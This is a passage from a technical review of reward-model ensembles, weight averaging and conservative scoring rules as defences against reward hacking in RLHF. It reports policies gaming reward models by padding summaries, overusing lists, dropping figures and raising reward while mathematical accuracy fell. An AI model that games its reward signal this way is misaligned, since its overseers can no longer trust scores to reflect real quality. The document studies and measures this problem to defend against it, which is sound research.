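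The comparison used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and ran PPO for 3,000 steps on general instructions. The reference was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model trained on the same preference data. The ensembles had four members trained with different random seeds, while WARM averaged the weights of three members trained at different learning rates.

With four or six experts per token, the merged reward model generally led to higher reference scores than WARM or any of the ensembles, including two with conservative rules. With two experts, it did not stay consistently ahead of the mean ensemble. *UMM-RM* does not report whether WARM or the mean ensemble led to higher scores. Its design could not have settled which method was better, because the two combined different models and different numbers of them.

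GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also judged the policies. This test did not include WARM. The table shows the results for policies trained against the merged experts.

| Experts per token | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Policy trained on the mean ensemble | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| 6 | Policy trained on the mean ensemble | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| 6 | Policy trained on a single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
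| 6 | Starting policy | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

With four experts, the merged model lost to the mean ensemble, although it had generally been ahead on the reference score. With six, it won by a small margin. Even the better of these two policies beat the starting policy only slightly more often than it lost. If PPO improved the policy so little by this judge's assessment, the comparison is weak evidence about which reward model was best.

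Another part of the study comes closer to comparing averaged weights with averaged outputs. Before merging, each layer of the reward model combines the outputs of its experts; after merging, it has a single expert with combined weights. Optimising a policy against each version gave mixed results. With four experts per token, the policy optimised against the merged version reached high reference scores earlier and then held fairly steady. With six, it reached a higher peak but then declined, while the score with the unmerged version generally continued to rise. The merged model scored a batch as fast as an ordinary reward model, whereas the unmerged version took 2.4 times as long and an ensemble of four took 4 times as long.

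The weight of the shared expert also affected reward hacking. With a weight of 0.1, the reward rose late in training while the reference score fell. Of the four settings tested, 0.75 gave the highest peak reference score and 0.5 gave the highest final one. The 0.1 setting is the closest of the four to a plain average of eight experts, because each of the other seven starts with a merging weight of about 0.13. Its result therefore counts against the idea that averaging diverse models is enough to protect against reward hacking. However, the shared weight applied during training as well as merging, so the experts themselves also differed between settings.

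### Merging value models that guide decoding

*Merge and Guide* compares the two methods in guided decoding, where the policy's parameters do not change. At each step, the system picks the token with the highest value of

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\gamma V(y_t)}$$

where π is the policy's probability for the token, V is the value model's estimate of the final reward and γ sets the strength of the guidance. Each value model serves one objective, such as helpfulness or humour, and a user chooses how much each objective counts. An ensemble applies these weights to the value models' outputs, and weight averaging applies them to their parameters.

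A value model either learns to predict the reward directly (explicit) or derives its estimate from how much reinforcement learning raised or lowered each token's probability (implicit). The table gives each method's hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs between two objectives its responses cover. Higher is better, but values are comparable only within a row.

| Objectives | Explicit, ensemble | Explicit, averaged weights | Implicit, ensemble | Implicit, averaged weights |
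|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 10.952 | 10.088 | 9.647 | 9.614 |
| Helpful and harmless | 7.175 | 7.036 | 7.118 | 7.022 |
| Faithful and well-liked summaries | 2.582 | 2.501 | 2.636 | 2.676 |

The ensemble scores higher in five of the six comparisons. Its lead is 8% of its own score for explicit models of helpfulness and humour, and about 3% or less in the other four. Plain weight averaging is therefore a good substitute for the ensemble here, though usually slightly worse. The main results for implicit models in *Merge and Guide* use a more elaborate merging procedure, Bone Soup, which raises the three scores in the last column to 9.654, 7.168 and 2.724, all slightly above the ensemble's.

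The merged models matched or beat the ensemble on controllability in every case in the main results, but the differences are tiny. Controllability is the share of pairs of user settings for which changing the weights moved every reward in the requested direction. The scores are consistent with 11 settings, which make 55 pairs, in which case the largest rise in the table, from 0.945 to 0.982, is a difference of two pairs.

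These results don't show which method is more resistant to reward hacking. The same reward models supplied the training signal for the value models and scored the final responses, so a value model that steered the policy towards a reward model's errors would have received a better score. *Merge and Guide* used GPT-4 as an outside judge only to compare merged guidance with a method other than ensembling. The members also had different objectives, whereas WARM averages reward models trained for the same one.

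### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

Direct comparisons of averaged models and ensembles under optimisation are scarce, and choosing between them by their accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows this problem in generative reward models, which read two responses and write a verdict instead of returning a score. It compares two kinds of these models and does not test ensembles or weight averaging. One kind gives only the verdict and was trained on labelled examples. The other writes out its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning.

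The task was creative writing. A reference judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labelled pairs of human-written stories. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. Each smaller judge was then used to train policies by online DPO (direct preference optimisation). In this method, the policy repeatedly writes two new stories, the judge chooses one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

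The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on fixed pairs at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality, according to the same reference, in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, the gap averaged 126 Elo points in their favour, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero in five settings. These intervals account for uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not for variation between training runs. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more quality after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

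A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy it trained, even within a single training run. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several stages and trained policies with each version. The 250-step version agreed with the reference on 79.2% of fixed pairs and the 300-step version on 82.3%, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Using a larger judge improved the policy more reliably, at least among verdict-only judges. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised peak quality from 1,488 to 1,719 Elo.

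It is less certain that the verdict-only judges trained better writers. The reference judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared those judges' preferences. Highly rated policies could also be very repetitive. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from two of the settings. It chose the verdict-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm an advantage.

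## Errors that all members share

Neither ensembling nor weight averaging removes an error that every member makes. Ramé and colleagues concede, for example, that if all the members favor longer responses, their weight average probably will too.

The benefit of either method therefore depends on how much the members' errors differ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking while a model generates its answers, gives the limit for normally distributed errors. If the better response leads by 1 point, and the members' errors have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $c$, the share of pairs that a growing ensemble ranks correctly levels off at

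$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{c}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier example, where $s$ is 1.5 and a single member ranks 25% of pairs wrongly, no number of members brings this below about 19% at a correlation of 0.6, or below about 7% at 0.2.

Prediction ensembles can reduce the correlation between their members' errors in more ways than weight averaging can. Weight averaging needs members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so they can differ only in things like data order, learning rate or the choice of preference data. Ensemble members can also differ in pretraining, architecture and size. These additional differences make ensembles more reliable, but so far they have not produced an ensemble whose members make independent errors.

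### What repeated pretraining changes

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much variety comes from pretraining alone. They pretrained T5 five times at each size, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

Besides Reddit summaries and assistant answers, the experiment covered a third task, XSum/NLI, where the goal is to write news summaries that are consistent with the article. The reward models for this task learned from labels on single examples instead of human comparisons.

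The 25 T5-XL reward models ranked 71.4% of held-out summary pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Differences between them appeared when one model selected the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its selections.

| Reward models scoring the choices (T5-XL) | Mean score, one random summary | Mean score, best of 64 | Share of the gain confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
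| The model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | 100% |
| Others with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 89% |
| Others with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 76% |

Thirteen percent of the gain was confirmed by models that shared the chooser's pretraining but not by models with different pretraining. The members of a finetune ensemble or a weight average would share this part of the error. Larger models did not solve the problem. With T5-base, models with the same pretraining confirmed 94% of the gain and models with different pretraining confirmed 80%. With T5-large, the shares were 92% and 74%. Even the gain that differently pretrained models confirm may not be real, because all 25 models learned from the same comparisons.

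Fine-tuning alone produced more variety in larger models. Two T5-base models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 for 59% of posts, whereas two T5-XL models did so for 43%. With different pretraining, the figures were 30% for T5-base and 26% for T5-XL. If this trend continues at larger sizes, restricting weight averaging to models with the same pretraining may hurt it less than the T5-base results suggest.

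Weight averaging also allows members to differ by being trained on separate preference data. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset and optimised a policy against one of them. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap understates reward hacking, because the two models were built on the same pretraining data and could still share errors.

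### Choosing and training with the two kinds of ensemble

With T5-XL members, pretrain ensembles chose better responses than finetune ensembles, and both did better than single reward models. The table gives best-of-N win rates, again with T5-XXL as the reference. N is 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant answers.

| Reward | Summaries, finetune | Summaries, pretrain | Assistant, finetune | Assistant, pretrain |
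|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single T5-XL reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on assistant answers.

The mean came first in every column, though the rules never differed by more than 2.4 points. On assistant answers, a finetune ensemble that used the mean beat a pretrain ensemble that used any other rule, so the choice of rule mattered more there than repeating the pretraining. Conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. For the T5-base pretrain ensemble, for example, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

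If a weight average performed as well as the finetune ensemble, it would gain 2.0 points on summaries and 2.6 on assistant answers, compared with 4.7 and 3.7 for the pretrain ensemble.

T5-XXL may share errors with the reward models it evaluates, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare responses. In best-of-N, its comparisons confirmed that single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble's lead over the finetune ensemble was significant on summaries but not on assistant answers.

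Reinforcement learning pushed the policy further, and the advantage of pretraining the members differently could then be much larger. The next table shows the average T5-XXL score of assistant policies trained against T5-base reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' predictions, and a lower KL penalty λ allows stronger optimisation.

| λ | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
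|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward hardly matters at the highest of these penalties, but at the lowest, the finetune ensemble loses nearly all of its score while the pretrain ensemble keeps most of its own.

Larger reward models narrowed the gap between pretrain and finetune ensembles. When T5-XL ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards, summary policies trained with the lowest KL penalty scored 2.37 with the pretrain ensemble and 2.36 with the finetune ensemble, compared with 1.73 with a single model. With the median, the scores were 2.43 and 2.21, respectively. These scores do not account for differences in KL. In plots that do, and that use the median, pretrain ensembles consistently did better on both tasks.

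When T5-XXL scored the outputs, reward hacking was most common with single reward models. It also appeared with many finetune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles only when their members were T5-base. Evaluation by PaLM-2-Large revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling at high KL even for T5-XL reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate the policy's quality. The same caution applies to any experiment whose reference model was trained on the members' training data.

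On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble improved results only slightly, and varying the pretraining made little difference. This may be because very short summaries rarely contradict the article, so every reward model leads the policy to write them.

### Reward hacks that survived

To find out what the ensembles had missed, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for sharp differences between the trained policies' outputs and the preference data. They found five in policies trained against the mean reward of pretrain ensembles of T5-large models.

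| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Longest sequence shared with the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| News summaries | Length fell rapidly | Labels on factual consistency, no comparisons |
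| News summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers | Labels on factual consistency, no comparisons |

The two changes in Reddit summaries show how optimisation magnifies a weak pattern. Human labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy's summaries became much longer than those the labellers had preferred. Lists are harder to explain because preferred and rejected answers contained them equally often.

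Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles fail here because all members give the changed responses higher scores. For lists, however, their results suggest that a strong bias in most members may be enough to raise the mean score. Lists rose to about 50% of responses in three of the five policies trained on a single member, and also in the policy trained on the ensemble. A conservative rule for combining scores might have reduced the effect of this bias, but the plots cover only the mean.

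Humans did not rate these outputs, so some of the changes may have been harmless. For example, a list can be a good answer to a request for book recommendations, but a policy that makes news summaries more consistent by leaving out the figures is harder to defend.

The proposed explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. Suppose five members add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 characters beyond the usual length. A summary that is 200 characters too long then gains 2 points by the mean, and the standard deviation between members is only 0.28. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a gain of 1.72, and taking the minimum gives 1.6. At 400 characters too long, all of these figures double, so the members disagree more, but all three rules still score the longer text higher. A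 weight average of similar members would also score it higher.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

The surviving hacks came to light because researchers compared the policy's outputs with the preference data. Looking at the members' scores alone would not have been enough, as Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Their analysis assumes that all members score on a common scale. In its simplest form, member $m$ gives a response the score

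$$r_m = q + a + u_m$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $a$ is the shared error and $u_m$ is the member's own error. The errors are independent of each other and average zero over the policy's responses. For the mean of M members, the variance of the error and the expected disagreement (the variance of the members' scores around their mean) are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

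The shared error appears only in the first formula, so disagreement can be a misleading guide to reliability. Consider two ensembles of five:

| Variance of the shared error | Variance of each member's own error | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The second ensemble has a tenth of the disagreement but more than three times the error variance.

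More scores from the same members would not help measure an error they all share. Suppose every member scores a long answer 2 points above a short one. The long answer may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every member may overrate the long one by 2 points. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, so no calculation on those scores can distinguish them. In general, adding any amount $h$ to a response's quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. To measure the shared error, a developer needs outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

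This result also limits the guarantee in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The guarantee requires the combined reward model to be close to the true reward, and the members' scores cannot be used to check this.

### How search exploits the error that remains

Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm that the remaining error can do in best-of-N. Let $v$ be the variance of the combined score's error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. If $q_{\text{best}}$ is the quality of the best of N responses and $q_{\text{chosen}}$ that of the response with the highest score, then

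$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{chosen}}\big] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log N}$$

The bound holds because the chosen response has the highest sum of quality and error, so its quality can fall below the best response's by no more than its error exceeds the best response's error. That excess is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the N responses. Each of these two errors has an expected size of at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$, which gives the factor of 2. The errors of different responses need not be independent.

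The bound grows with the square root of log N, so going from 8 responses to 1,000 raises it by only 82%. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, using five members instead of one lowers the bound by 18%, and no number of members can lower it by more than 23%. Raising N from 100 to about 870 cancels the improvement from using five members.

The argument uses only the error of the score used to choose a response, so it also holds for a weight-averaged model if $v$ is the variance of that model's error. It does not extend to ordinary reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab prove a version in which each new response may depend on earlier scores, but the errors must continue to average zero as the search proceeds, and they don't if a policy learns to produce overrated responses.

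The bound also tends to be far above the actual loss. In simulations with normally distributed errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and N, the average quality loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a developer cannot use it to predict how much quality a policy will lose.

### Measuring shared errors in real reward models

Measuring the shared error requires a stand-in for true quality, which has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in a reference reward model looks exactly like an error shared by all members, because the same noise enters every member's comparison with the reference. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, a noisy reference raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two references with independent errors lowered it to 0.623.

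If the reference shares the members' errors, the comparison underestimates those errors instead. For example, if T5-XXL overrates long summaries as much as the members do, comparing their scores with its own would not reveal that error. The measured shared error can therefore be too large or too small, and in practice references are rarely independent of the models they are used to evaluate.

Afrin and Shihab tested a mix of four open reward models: two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. Weight averaging could not combine all four because their architectures differ. Two small language models each generated 32 responses per prompt, and a reward model based on Llama 3 served as the reference. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would reduce the error variance as much as the actual members do. Overstatement is how far the chosen response's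 score exceeds the score the reference gives it.

| Responses from | Members | Effective number | Overstatement | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four reward models with three architectures were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.5. Noise in the reference could account for part of this correlation. Kohli (2026), cited by Afrin and Shihab, similarly found that the verdicts of a panel of nine leading language models from seven families were worth about two independent votes.

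The mix reduced overstatement by 33% and 46% but reduced the loss of quality in the chosen responses by only 10% and 16%. For the Qwen responses, one pair of DeBERTa models did as well as the mix of four, with a loss of 1.44. These comparisons use a single set of four models, so they can't separate the benefit of mixing architectures from the quality of the particular models.

A second test avoided part of this problem by using all 31 combinations of five reward models and checking answers to school mathematics problems against the correct solutions. SmolLM2 generated 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems, so no method of choosing among the answers could get more than 44 right.

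| Method of choosing | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 of 120 |
| Mean of five | 12 of 120 |
| Minimum of five | 13 of 120 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 of 120 |
| Weights chosen to minimise error variance | 13 of 120 |

The three more elaborate methods each beat the mean by one problem, which is no evidence of a real advantage. Using five models gained 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The reduction in overstatement was much clearer. SmolLM2 got only about 3% of its answers right, so we can learn little from this test about choosing among a capable policy's answers.

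Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guarantee for this mathematics task from their theory, using 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance. In all 855 settings, the guarantee was no tighter than the limits already set by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

Outside mathematics, the reference reward model may itself be unreliable. Two reference reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When they disagree this much, the measured loss depends heavily on which one a researcher chooses.

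### Mixing different kinds of model

The best evidence for mixed ensembles comes from tests on fixed pairs. *BaseReward* averages the scores of reward models built on Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 3, two families of models for text and images. A third member, based on the text-only Qwen 3, scores only text tasks.

| Reward | Average on image-and-text benchmarks | Average on text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
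| Qwen 2.5 VL alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL 3 alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Mean of the two | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Mean with the text-only model added | 82.6 | 82.7 |

On image tasks, the two families' errors differed enough that their mean beat both. On text, the mean was slightly worse than InternVL 3 alone, because Qwen 2.5 VL was much weaker there. Adding the text-only model brought the ensemble to only 1.6 points above InternVL 3. The comparison does not include the text-only model alone, so it doesn't show whether the full ensemble beats its best member on text. The third member may therefore have helped because it is a strong specialist, not because it added diversity.

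Variety helps much less when the members are weak. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small language models from five families as judges. The models had to identify the best of four responses, which a random guess would do 25% of the time. When they rated each response separately, they averaged 17.3%, partly because ties and badly formatted verdicts counted as wrong. Ranking all four together gave 21.0%, and comparing them in pairs 19.7%.

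Combining reward models that do worse than chance can lower accuracy further. If three models each pick the better of two responses 40% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 35% of the time. If each model is right 60% of the time, the vote is right 65% of the time. A developer therefore has to check that each model does better than chance on the task before relying on differences in their errors to improve the ensemble.

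Wang and colleagues raised the average accuracy of these small models to 34.5% by changing how they score responses. Each model reads only the response and predicts the instruction behind it, and the reward is the word overlap between the predicted instruction and the real one. A mix of reward models that score in different ways might have less correlated errors than a mix of architectures trained on the same comparisons, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. If every member of an ensemble used the new method, a response could earn a higher score from all of them by repeating the instruction.

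Even members from different model families can fail together when a policy is optimised against them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged the rewards from four evaluators, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The average was smoother than a single evaluator's reward, but the policy still learned to exploit it, and the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics fell. This is an imperfect test of diversity because the Qwen evaluator was the policy itself, and all four evaluators were language models answering a prompt rather than reward models trained on preferences.

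The reward was the mean of the logarithms of the four evaluators' probabilities of answering "Yes" when asked about the solution. This should have made the reward hard to exploit, because one firm rejection lowers it sharply. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.29. The wrong solutions that earned high rewards late in training were therefore probably ones that none of the four firmly rejected.

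## What disagreement between members adds

Weight averaging produces one score per response. A prediction ensemble of the same members also shows how much their scores differ, and a wide spread may mean that some of them are wrong. A developer can use the spread to lower the reward for responses the members disagree on, limit how far the policy moves toward those responses, or decide which responses people should label next.

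The spread of the members' predictions cannot reveal an error they all share, and how much it helps with other errors is disputed. Penalising disagreement worked well in reinforcement learning with small reward models and many wrong labels, but in a later test it often did worse than a single reward model. Several newer methods estimate uncertainty from one reward model, so a developer who averages weights may still have some estimate of uncertainty.

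### Two rules that penalise disagreement

Coste and colleagues tested two conservative rules. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest of the members' scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean:

$$r_{\text{WCO}} = \min_m r_m, \qquad r_{\text{UWO}} = \bar r - \kappa\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m - \bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

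Suppose five members all score a response 0, and the policy then finds a phrase that makes one of them overrate it by $z$ points. The mean score rises by $z/5$ and the variance by $0.16z^2$.

| Overrating by one member | Mean | WCO | UWO, κ = 0.1 | UWO, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 points | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 points | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |

With the mean, the policy gains more the more the faulty member overrates the policy's output, but with UWO and κ at 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.25 points of overrating and becomes a loss beyond 2.5 points.

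The same rules can also penalize good responses. If one member underrates a response by 5 points, the mean falls by 1, UWO with κ = 0.5 falls by 3, and WCO falls by the full 5. A single bad member can therefore cause a response to be rejected under WCO.

WCO has no setting to tune, but the right value of κ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a κ that suits one ensemble may be far too large for another. Both rules also require the members' scores to share a zero point.

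### Tests with small reward models and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated the Gao experiment with open models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The reference was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and human preferences for simulating RLHF. The starting policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the reference model labelled one as better. For the noisy version, they swapped 25% of the labels, which is about how often human labellers disagree.

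Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial output layer and the order of the data.

In best-of-N with the 44-million-parameter models, all three ensembles, including the plain mean, ended with reference scores well above the average for a single reward model. The improvement was about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives "up to 70%"). With noisy labels, the mean ensemble's reference score eventually started to fall, while the scores for WCO and UWO did not.

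These percentages overstate the improvement. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the zero is set. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, the answers that the ensembles chose beat those that single reward models chose only about 58% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, PPO ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight λ of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. When the labels were noisy, a single reward model needed a λ of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered the policy's quality a lot. The mean ensemble did best with a λ of 0.1, ten times the value that worked for WCO and UWO.

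The ensembles also remained stable over 10,000 steps. Four members did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

### How much the conservative rules add to the mean

The headline gains combine the benefits of having five members and of penalising their disagreement. The win rates in the appendix can be used to roughly separate the two. All the results below come from reward models trained with 25% of the labels swapped. The win rates are against a single reward model, so 50% would mean no improvement. UWO uses κ = 0.5.

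| Method | Size of each member | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N, most of the gain comes from the mean. With the largest members, for example, the mean adds 22.3 points to the even chance of 50%, and the penalty adds another 1.5. In PPO, the penalty adds 7 to 8 points, more than the mean does.

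A likely reason is that best-of-N can only choose among responses that the starting policy writes, whereas PPO can move the policy towards whatever one faulty member overrates. The members' scores support this. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean score, but only by about 20% under UWO with κ at 0.1.

How well conservative rules work seems to depend heavily on the setting, however. Eisenstein and colleagues, who added no wrong labels and used larger members, found that the mean did about as well as the conservative rules. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies against a three-member ensemble that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation. The ensemble did worse than a single reward model with all four policies tested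 on Reddit summaries, but better with both policies tested on AlpacaFarm instructions.

The ensemble in that test may have been weak. It had three members, the number at which Coste's results were noticeably worse, and each was smaller than the single reward model. Member size does not explain the worst result, though. With a Pythia policy of 1 billion parameters, the win rate was 6.1% with small members and 5.9% with members as large as the single model, compared with 21.0% for the single model. Ono and colleagues list the settings they searched for the other trained methods but none for the strength of the disagreement penalty, so a badly chosen value could have caused the poor results. They also did not test the mean of the same three members, which would have shown whether the penalty or the ensemble caused the problem.

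### Two findings about wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues concluded in *WARM* that ensembling does not improve robustness to wrong labels. With the same share of wrong labels, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles clearly improved the policy and that conservative ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimisation. The findings are compatible because the first concerns robustness to wrong labels, while the second concerns how well the policy performs.

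| | *WARM* | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the ensemble | 2 | 5 |
| Rule | Mean | Mean, WCO and UWO |
| Main evidence on wrong labels | Share of wrong training labels reproduced | Reference score of new responses |
| Comparison | Weight average of the same two members | Single reward models |

All members of an ensemble are trained on the same wrong labels. If every member memorises a label that marks the worse of two summaries as the better one, averaging their scores doesn't remove the error. But memorising wrong labels also distorts the scores of other responses, in ways that can differ between members. One member may overrate a new response that another underrates, so their mean can be more accurate than either.

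The variance that Coste's group measured fits this account. At the start of PPO, before the policy had changed, members trained on noisy labels disagreed much more about its responses than members trained on correct labels. The wrong labels had therefore produced errors that varied between members, which an ensemble can reduce and a conservative rule can detect.

Ramé and colleagues could still be right that weight averaging handles wrong labels better than the mean does. In their best-of-N test with swapped labels, the weight average of two members selected better summaries than the ensemble of the same two. But neither paper compares a weight-averaged model with WCO or UWO. A fair test would train five members from a common output layer, so that their weights can be averaged, and then optimise separate policies against the merged model, the mean, WCO and UWO. Coste's members would be unsuitable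 because they started from different random output layers.

Such a test should also include systematic labelling mistakes, because both groups swapped labels at random. If every member learns the same mistake, there is little disagreement to penalise.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Penalizing disagreement assumes that members disagree most where they are most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries and found only a weak relationship between disagreement and error.

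They first tried to use disagreement to reduce labelling. They repeatedly drew 16 random pairs of summaries and used an ensemble to choose the one expected to be most informative, until they had 4,096 human labels. One method chose the pair on which the members' predictions varied most. Another picked a member at random and followed its highest predicted reward. A third ignored disagreement and chose the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to even. They then trained reward models with 417 million parameters on the chosen pairs, and none of the methods significantly improved on random choice.

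The third method probably failed because an average prediction near 50% can have two causes. If all ten members give the first summary a 55% chance of winning, they predict that people would be nearly evenly split, and one more label would do little to improve them. If five members predict 90% and five predict 20%, the average is also 55%, but at least some members must be wrong. Disagreement between members should distinguish these cases, so its failure needed a different explanation.

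For a more direct test, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from those predictions and trained ensembles on part of the data. Because they knew the correct probability for every pair, they could compare the ensemble's error with the disagreement between its members. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking pairs by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error. The correlation rose modestly with more members and larger models. Giving each member a different random half of the data made no significant difference.

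They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Weight averaging also requires members with common pretraining, so the disagreement lost by merging them is the kind that tracked error only weakly in this test. Members pretrained separately or built on different architectures might disagree in more informative ways.

Disagreement between members could still help during policy training. This test used ordinary summaries, but optimising a policy may produce responses that one member scores very inaccurately. Disagreement could flag those responses even if it ranks ordinary errors poorly.

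### Using the spread to restrain the policy

Instead of lowering the reward of disputed responses, Banerjee and colleagues used disagreement to strengthen the KL penalty. Their ten Gemma-2B reward models supply a mean score $\bar r$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each response. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y|x)}\right]$$

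If all responses had the same variance, this would be the ordinary KL-penalised objective. With unequal variances, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{sft}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

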